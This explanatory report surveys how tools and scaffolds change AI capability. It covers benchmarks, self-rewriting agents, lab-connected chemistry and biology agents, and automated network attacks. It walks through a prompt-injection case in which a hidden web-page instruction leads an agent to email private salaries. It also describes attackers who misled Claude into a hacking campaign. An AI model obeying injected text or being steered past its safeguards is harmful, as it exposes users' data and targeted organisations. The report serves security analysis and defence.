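On Chartography, the tools were an image cropper and a computer with the chart on it, so the model could enlarge part of a chart or write code to measure it. These tools affected scores much more than the choice of model did. Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 13 points when neither had tools and by about 3 points when both did. Opus 5 with tools scored nearly twice as much as Fable 5.1 without them.

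The ArXivMath gain is small partly because the model had little room to improve. Anthropic ran each problem four times, and without tools the model failed only 17 of the 196 runs. With tools it failed 5 fewer, so the tools eliminated about three in ten of its failures, compared with about three in four on Chartography.

The tools matter less on Humanity's Last Exam, which mostly tests knowledge and reasoning. Tools also weren't the only factor in Mythos Preview's result, because the version with tools could use up to 3 million tokens, with the scaffold condensing the record as it worked. An agent that can search may also find the answers to a public test online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for answers copied from such sites.

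Web search added even less on a newer test of knowledge across academic disciplines. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) gave five frontier models unlimited use of their developers' search tools, and their scores rose by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The weakest and strongest models gained the most, so the benefit did not consistently rise or fall with ability.

A small net gain can also mean that tools fixed many answers but spoiled nearly as many. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding small details in crowded images, counted the questions each model got right only with tools and those it got right only without them. For one weaker model, tools corrected 26 answers and spoiled 17. For stronger models, tools corrected far more answers than they spoiled. A model that uses a tool badly can therefore appear to gain almost nothing from it, while a more capable successor may get the corrections without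 most of the losses.

How a model calls its tools can matter as much as which tools it has. Under the Model Context Protocol, the model usually requests one tool at a time. In "code mode", it writes a short program that calls several tools and returns only what the model needs. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared the two methods with the same tools and three open-weight models. Code mode raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points for a Qwen model and 19.3 for a Nemotron model. A Gemma model's success rate did not clearly change, but the model used 70% fewer tokens.

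### Do elaborate scaffolds help?

Several comparisons suggest that an elaborate scaffold adds little to a model that its developer has trained to use tools.

METR usually measures agents in two general-purpose scaffolds of its own. One is a plain ReAct loop of reasoning and tool calls. The other, Triframe, has copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before each step. Critics suspected that these scaffolds understated what models could do in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models.

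METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested that suspicion by measuring the length of task that an agent can complete half the time. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in the plain loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. To judge whether the differences might be due to chance, METR resampled its results. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamples, which is practically a tie. Codex did so in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

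METR also looked for faults that could have put the commercial scaffolds at a disadvantage. It read transcripts of tasks where those scaffolds had done much worse and corrected some scoring errors. It then quadrupled Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code to 32 million, which barely changed the result.

On METR's tasks, Opus 4.5 did just as well in a plain loop as in Claude Code. This suggests that, at least for those tasks, most of the advance in coding agents in late 2025 came from the model, although some programmers credited the combination of the two. However, METR's agents work alone, while programmers usually check on Claude Code and correct it as it works. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user. A scaffold that makes it easier for programmers and agents to collaborate could be valuable without improving scores for unsupervised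 work.

Other comparisons of coding scaffolds found that the choice of scaffold affected token use much more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, ran two models in several scaffolds. For either model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Anthropic found something similar when it had Fable 5.1 rebuild programs from their compiled versions. A team of five agents reached an average score of 0.6 in half the time one agent took, but used more tokens. Another arrangement, in which a lead agent created helpers as needed, achieved the highest final score.

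*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared models and scaffolds across many tests. After adjusting for the difficulty of each test, it found that the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds.

That average can hide large effects for particular pairings of scaffold and model, because it assumes each scaffold has the same effect on every model. If a scaffold helps one model and hinders another, the two effects partly cancel. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no scaffold led consistently on its set of hard tasks, and that the better choice depended on the model. With one DeepSeek model, for example, a scaffold scored 14 points higher than a simpler one over two runs.

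### Cases where the scaffold made a large difference

Some comparisons found much larger gaps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each pairing of model and scaffold had three attempts at every question, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, another had the model write a plan before carrying it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

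On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 points when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software defect, and 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. The results did not support Starace's prediction that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models. Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

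Two features of the design probably inflated the gaps. The plain loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the comparison mixed the effects of the scaffolds and the tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. A separate planning step may have partly replaced the reasoning the models would normally do, and might add much less with that mode on.

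*Harness-Bench* (2026) suggests that whether more capable models depend less on their scaffolds may vary with the scoring. It tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Under a lenient pass mark, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (correlation −0.73). When only fully correct results counted, the relationship disappeared (correlation +0.16). The choice of scaffold may therefore still matter for a strong model when a task requires complete success.

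A model can lose most of its score if its scaffold is unsuitable or badly connected to the test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results for repairing faults in real software, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in a scaffold designed for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. These scaffolds differ in many ways, so it is unclear which feature caused the drops. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one.

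The most dramatic recent gain was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an agent must work out by playing. The official scaffold was kept simple to make comparisons between companies fair. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also discarded the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

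OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the record with a summary when it grew too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has a commercial interest in both the model and the interface it recommends, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, later found a larger difference with a newer model.

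ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on games that are not public. In the standard scaffold, where the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%. In a scaffold that kept the model's private reasoning and summarised long records, it reached 99.9%. The gain was largest at the low-effort setting, where the model had little time to reason. The score there rose from 17.5% to 98.0%, and the cost of the test fell from about $38,000 to $21,000.

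None of these gains required a complex scaffold. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and the second scaffold restored that access. METR's results are consistent with this, since a simple loop may be enough if it provides the tools and memory the model learned to rely on in training, leaving little for extra planners and reviewers to fix. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* reports that the third-placed entrant in an ARC-AGI-3 competition built a scaffold that could generate several possible moves and choose among them, but got its best score with all the extra components switched off.

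This explanation doesn't fit every case. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% by itself on GDP.pdf, a test built on 100 prompts about real-world documents. An internal Anthropic scaffold raised that to 72.7%, and Python tools raised it to 87.6%. As with Chartography, a model trained to use tools still gained a great deal from the right ones.

The evidence therefore supports the concern that a model may have an ability that a particular scaffold almost entirely hides. Someone who finds the obstacle can then produce a large jump in performance by changing a setting, as OpenAI did. There is little evidence that clever scaffolding routinely makes a frontier model much more capable.

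### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

A coding agent can make these improvements to its own scaffold, because a scaffold is a computer program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that did this repeatedly while the underlying model stayed the same. The system started as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a very simple scaffold that could run commands and edit files.

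In each round, the system selected an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examined its own test records, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system then tested the new version on programming tasks and archived it if it could still edit code. Keeping weaker versions was useful because some later led to better ones.

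After 80 rounds, the system's success rate on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The improvements were fairly ordinary. The original editing tool could only display or replace a whole file, while later versions could view selected lines and replace specific passages. Later versions also made several attempts and had a model choose the best one. Much of the gain thus came from fixing a crude starting point. The final agent was only comparable to the best open-source scaffold designed by people, and worse than the leading proprietary systems.

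Testing many versions and reporting the best also exaggerates progress, because the best score is partly luck. Results from Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, give an idea of how much. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The real improvement was substantial, but about a third smaller than it first appeared.

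The agent's ability to edit itself also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues had the original, unchanged agent write all the modifications, progress soon levelled off. A greedier version of the search reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The full run took about two weeks and was expensive, but it required no access to the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues worked at universities, research institutes and an AI company other than Anthropic, and used Anthropic's model as paying customers do.

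Other self-improving agents have shown gains of a similar size. SICA, which also edits its own code, went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench problems in 15 rounds, during which it wrote a better editor and tools for locating named parts of a program. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which goes further by changing its tools in the middle of a task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench problems using a small Qwen model. These systems used different models and different sets of problems, so we can't tell from the rising scores how much the methods have improved.

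The most important result for the release of new models came when Zhang and colleagues put other models into the finished scaffold. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23.0% in the original scaffold to 33.0% in the improved one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, scored 19.0% in the original scaffold, no better than its predecessor. In the improved scaffold it scored 59.5%, a large advance that required no further development of the scaffold.

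## What have tools changed in chemistry, biology and hacking?

Most of the measured gains from tools are on harmless tasks such as coding, exam questions and puzzle games. Chemistry, biology and hacking matter more for safety, but few studies in these fields change only the tools while keeping the model fixed. The clearest exception is in hacking.

### A model connected to a chemistry laboratory

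OpenAI's red team had linked GPT-4 to chemistry databases and suppliers' catalogues. Within a month of the model's release in March 2023, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had linked it to laboratory equipment. Their paper, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), describes an agent that could search the web, run Python code, consult equipment manuals and send programs to a robot that measures and mixes liquids.

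In the main test, the researchers loaded the robot with chemicals and asked the agent to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon-based molecules. The agent looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the quantities and wrote a program for the robot. It used the wrong name for a heating and shaking device, then found the correct name in the manual and fixed the program. Chemical analysis then detected the intended product of each reaction.

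The researchers chose that device because the manufacturer released it after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have operated it from memory. The manual supplied a missing step, as the timetable does in the school trip example. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on a commercial laboratory that customers control remotely through its own command language. GPT-4 did not know the language, but once it had a guide to the commands, it picked suitable ones in every example the researchers tried.

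It is less clear how much the tools improved the agent's chemistry. Boiko and colleagues did not measure how well GPT-4 chose ingredients without web search, and they reported demonstrations rather than success rates. The agent's choices varied from run to run. Its plan for making the sweetener aspartame left out part of the final molecule. It also proposed a compound as a new cancer drug, but nobody made or tested it.

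The researchers also asked the agent to plan the synthesis of controlled drugs and known chemical weapons. It offered a synthesis in 4 of 11 cases and refused in the other 7. Five of the refusals came only after a web search turned up more information about the substance, so the search tool sometimes helped the agent recognise a danger. Boiko and colleagues warned that a user could easily mislead the agent, and that it was less likely to recognise a harmful compound that nobody had described before. Nobody tried the four plans, so the exercise doesn't show whether they would have worked.

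### Biological design software and automated laboratories

Later agents have used software that designs proteins. In *The Virtual Lab of AI Agents Designs New SARS-CoV-2 Nanobodies* (2025), Swanson, Wu and colleagues gave several copies of a language model different roles, such as immunologist and computational biologist, and had them hold meetings on how to find nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) that would bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

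The language model agents relied on three existing specialised programs for the biological predictions. These programs evaluate protein sequences, predict their structures and estimate how well they bind. The agents chose the programs and wrote the code that linked them. Human scientists made the 92 resulting designs in a laboratory and found two that bound better to recent variants. Since this was a demonstration, it can't show how much better or faster the agents were than a biologist with the same software.

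Automated laboratories let a model learn from experiments as well as design them. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots. GPT-5 proposed mixtures for producing a protein without living cells, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of producing the protein was 40% below the previous best. But laboratories have long used statistical software to choose their next experiments, so this result doesn't show how much GPT-5 added beyond what such software could have achieved with the same robots.

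Both projects had beneficial aims, and neither tested whether an agent could complete a dangerous project. People also did much of the practical work, such as preparing materials. The projects show that general-purpose models can now operate specialised biological tools, but not that these tools make a weapon feasible.

### Do models help novices?

Much of the concern about biology is that a model might let people with little training do what only experts could before. Anthropic tested part of this idea before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, by giving small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous in this way, so it released Opus 4 with stronger protections.

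Completing an experiment still takes much more than a good written plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models. Their tasks represented the stages of a research project on viruses.

The models made no detectable difference to the main result. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the whole core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The models could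 therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.

The two trials don't contradict each other, because they measured different things, and a model can help a novice write a much better plan without giving them the manual skill to carry it out. However, participants in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and had no robots. An automated laboratory could take over some of the manual work that most of them failed to complete. Boiko and colleagues argued in 2023 that commercial remote laboratories were safer than privately connected machines, because the company running the laboratory can screen requests and monitor the work.

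### One model, with and without a layer of commands

An attack on an organisation's computer network usually takes many steps. The attacker breaks into one machine and uses it to reach others until they find one that holds something valuable. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, tested whether language models could carry out such attacks by themselves, as a security team might when hired to look for weaknesses. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The goal was to copy important files in 10 of them and to gain full control of certain machines in the other 30.

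In the basic setup, the model wrote commands for the attacker's computer, guided by a prompt that the researchers wrote with a security expert. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, did best with this setup in preliminary tests. It succeeded on only 3 of the 40 networks, even though capturing one valuable item in any of five attempts counted as success.

Singer and colleagues read the records to find out why models failed. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of the commands had nothing to do with the goal. Even when a model chose a useful task, it often wrote the wrong commands for it, and one failed step could hide the steps after it. The record a model had to work from also grew long, reaching about 54,000 tokens after 108 commands in one run.

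The researchers then added a layer of software, called Incalmo, between the model and the network. The model chose among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional software carried them out. Other programs stored what the attack had discovered and worked out which routes were open, and the model could retrieve this information when needed. With the layer, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. Further tests on 10 of the networks showed which parts of the layer mattered.

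| What the model could use | Model | Networks on which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands and an expert's prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
| The full layer | Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
| The full layer | Ten models from three companies | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| The stored information, but no broad tasks | The same ten models | 0 of 10 |
| The broad tasks, but no direct access to the stored information | Several models | 1 to 5 fewer than with the full layer |

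The first two rows compare the same model on the same networks, so the improvement came from the software layer around it. Model size mattered much less. On one network, based on the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax, Sonnet 4 copied a single file with ordinary commands, while Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, copied every database with the layer.

Incalmo showed that the models could already plan an attack once they were able to express the plan as a series of broad tasks, but they still needed conventional software to carry it out. When Singer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 perform all five kinds of task itself, it failed on all three networks they tried. Conventional software was not enough on its own either. Caldera, an established program for simulating attacks, made almost no progress despite having more than 1,000 built-in actions. Caldera differs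 from Incalmo in other ways, though, so this comparison is less exact than the one with Sonnet 4.

Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. But the networks had no defenders and contained only publicly known weaknesses. The researchers also designed the layer after studying failures on 10 of the networks, which probably helped it on those. Even with the layer, Sonnet 4 captured everything valuable on only 9 of the 40 networks, and it sometimes stopped after finding one item.

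METR found no such gap between coding scaffolds, but developers train their models heavily for coding. Singer and colleagues, by contrast, suspected that their models had been trained on few examples of attacks that span many machines. A purpose-built layer may therefore help most on tasks where the model's training is weakest.

### An espionage campaign with ordinary tools

In November 2025, Anthropic described a real hacking campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, a coding agent, with existing security software. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

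The attackers mostly relied on open-source programs that security professionals use for authorised tests. They connected these programs to Claude through the Model Context Protocol and persuaded the model that it was working for a legitimate security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

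The campaign was a crime, so there was no controlled comparison with the same group working without Claude. Human hackers had used similar programs for years, but a model that could operate them for hours with little supervision was new. The model could not have entered a network without those programs. Anthropic published few technical details that other security companies could have used to check its account, so the estimate of Claude's share of the work depends on Anthropic's own analysis.

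### The UK's hardest simulated network

A year later, the strongest models needed far less help from specialised software. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests frontier models on simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two early ranges as small, undefended company networks where the model starts with access to part of the system. A version of Claude Mythos Preview solved the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved the first in 3 of 10.

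AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, a US security company helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The range has separate systems for corporate work, management and research, encrypted traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

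AISI gave each model a computer with standard security-testing software and the goal of taking control of the research system. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, therefore gives a much shorter time than the median.

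All three models had the same network and goal, so the difference between them came mainly from the models. The Astra models tested hypotheses about the network's defences, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired tools as they went. In Singer's experiment, people had to write the specialised layer in advance. When a model can make its own tools, it is harder to separate the model's contribution from the tools' contribution, because a list of the tools that testers supplied no longer covers everything the agent used.

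The conditions of the test limit what it shows about real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public would not have had the same system. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion, and AISI had disabled one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they could skip part of the attack.

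Other differences are harder to weigh. Zero Energy was small and used no cloud services, unlike the networks of most organisations. It also had no real employees and none of the neglected old systems that companies accumulate. Attackers often exploit both, so lacking them may have made the range harder to attack in some respects.

Zorz reports that AISI expected better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance to improve the results. The Astra models already succeeded in every completed run, so such changes could only make them faster or cheaper on this range. The changes might help GPT-5.6 Sol more, since its failures occurred in the scaffold AISI used and might not recur in a better one. Sonnet 4 also looked nearly incapable of attacking a network until Singer and colleagues changed the software around it.

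### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had found signs of this ability during the summer. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. This is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

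A model meets the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working ways to exploit them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access", so the finding is about the model combined with tools.

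Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the training data included material about those flaws, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. It did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

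In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could take effect when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a well-protected operating system. These findings are closer to what the Critical definition describes than a benchmark score is. But because experts led the assessments, it is harder to judge what Astra would have done alone. OpenAI's published scores are for the version offered to approved security users, not the one it planned to offer everyone.

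Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results from FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. FrontierCyber is a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, while CyScenarioBench requires planning and carrying out a complete attack.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
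|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Astra roughly doubled its predecessor's score on most of these tests and more than quadrupled it on the easy challenges. Neither model could solve the elite challenges. The earlier upgrade from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol had made less difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most serious flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found.

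Irregular's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber come from whichever scaffold worked best. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but each score measures the model and scaffold together. The comparison shows that the best available system became much stronger with Astra. It can't show how much of either score came from the scaffold, or how well Astra would do in a scaffold designed for it.

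### What attackers were using in late 2026

Attacks outside the laboratory have been less sophisticated. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned on 3 November 2026 of a possible surge in incidents. Horne said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on an enormous scale.

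Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using scaffolds originally designed for authorised security tests. They combined these with cheap open-weight models or with access to closed models bought from illicit resellers. The NCSC named six such scaffolds, including Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

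The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited, and judged that their tools offered no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The agents' advantage was that they worked quickly, searched exhaustively, learned from failed attempts immediately and cost little to run against many targets. They were also easy to detect because they generated so much activity, although the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier. It thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

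A familiar method can still do more damage when it takes less time and effort. An exposed password that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, and an organisation that was once too small to justify a hacker's time may become worth attacking. But the NCSC cannot tell from its observations how much of the effect comes from the scaffolds and how much from the models, because both improved during 2026 and it could not observe the same attackers working without either.

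On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, it used stronger language in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* than it had in November. The two assessments are compatible because the November one described attacks by people with cheap, widely available systems, while the December results came from two of the strongest closed models, running without safeguards and doing original security research. AISI regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, since anyone can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public.

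## Can tools that are harmless alone be dangerous together?

If an agent has a file reader, a web browser and an email account, a stranger may be able to trick it into sending out its user's private documents, even though every tool is working as intended. These tools look harmless compared with chemistry software and hacking scaffolds, which are so obviously sensitive that anyone connecting them to a model has a reason to be careful.

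### Private files, web pages and email

Suppose an office manager uses an agent with tools for reading company files, opening web pages and sending email. A reviewer has checked each tool separately and found nothing wrong. The manager asks the agent to compare the salaries in a staff spreadsheet with those at other companies.

1. The agent opens the spreadsheet, and the scaffold adds the salaries to the model's text.
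2. The agent opens a web page about pay. The stranger who wrote the page has hidden an instruction in it to email the salaries to a certain address. The scaffold adds this to the text as well.
3. The model outputs a request to send the email, and the scaffold carries it out.

This is a prompt injection attack. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the attack works because the user's request and the web page end up in the same sequence of tokens, and models can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

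Removing any one of the tools appears to stop the theft, because the model needs the file reader to get the salaries, the browser to receive the stranger's instruction, and email to send the salaries outside the company. A reviewer who checks one tool at a time misses the danger, which lies in the path from the stranger's text to the private data and out again. Login details have a similar limitation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

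Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. One tool can supply several of these abilities. An email account supplies all three, because it holds private messages, receives messages from strangers and can send new ones. A browser can send data out as well as bring in untrusted content, because the web address it requests can contain stolen information. The manager's agent could therefore leak the salaries through its browser, even without the email tool.

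Willison lists 17 products and services in which people had found this kind of flaw by June 2025, including ChatGPT plugins in May 2023. The vendors quickly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leak. But when users connect tools from different suppliers, as the Model Context Protocol encourages, they may recreate the problem in a combination no vendor has checked.

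Harmless tools can also be dangerous together without an attacker. *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a medical report and send it to a group of colleagues. Downloading files and sending messages are both routine, and the risk comes from sending this document to these people. The researchers used a language model to help write 1,200 risky requests, half of which involved more than one application. Models were better at recognising danger when prompted to assess the request, the tools and the interaction between them, but they still missed some risks, especially those that came from the interaction.

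### Removing part of the path

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

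If a task requires all three, the agent should get approval for its actions from a person or some other reliable check. The rule is named after one for programmers of the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019. Chromium's rule allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges.

In his newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison welcomed Meta's third property because it is broader than the trifecta, which covers only data theft. A hijacked agent could also delete files or place an order without sending the attacker any private data.

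Under Meta's rule, the office manager could limit the agent in several ways. The agent could read only web pages from trusted sources, or do its research in a session with no access to company files. It could also use both the files and the web but leave every email for the manager to approve. Meta also allows some changes during a session, so the agent could search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the spreadsheet.

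Each option makes the agent slower or less useful, and Meta accepts that some popular uses will not fit the rule. OpenAI's Dots, for example, can have all three properties at once, although OpenAI lets users set rules for what a dot may do. Meta also warns that people may approve a request without reading it, and that the rule does not protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes.

Developers need such restrictions because they cannot reliably filter out malicious instructions. Willison's newsletter describes a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and human testers defeated all of them.

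OpenAI has since reported high resistance in a newer model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, but 97.13% of those hidden in outside content. At the lower rate, an attacker who could make 24 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, and strangers have many opportunities to try against an agent that reads email all day.

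Stopping data from leaking out is also harder than it seems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced an optional setting to protect higher-risk users from prompt injection. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed the setting and accessed an entire chat history, and that OpenAI had then fixed the flaw.

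### What the number of combinations leaves out

The number of tool combinations a developer would have to test before allowing them grows quickly with the number of tools. With n tools, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 100 tools form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. At one minute per triple, testing all the triples would take 112 days of continuous work, and adding one more tool would create another 4,950. Even these tests would not cover every case, since the result may depend on the order in which the agent uses the tools and on what the user has asked for.

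There are too many combinations to test them all, but most are harmless. A calculator, a weather service and a unit converter can't leak a salary spreadsheet in any order. Suppose 20 of the 100 tools read private data, 10 read text from strangers and 15 send messages, with no tool doing more than one of these things. Then 20 × 10 × 15 = 3,000 triples complete the path, which is less than 2% of the total. A developer can find them by labelling each tool correctly, without testing any triples.

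In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often pairs of seemingly harmless skills cause harm. A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The researchers collected 4,000 skills from two public marketplaces and looked for eight harmful outcomes, such as stolen passwords and destroyed files. About 98% of the skills they selected passed each of three security scanners, which examine skills one at a time.

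The researchers then ran unmodified pairs in an isolated environment, with prompts that described only a harmless task.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Share that caused the harm under test |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.1% |
| By their relevance to the harmful outcome | 7.1% |
| By whether their functions complemented each other | 17.0% |

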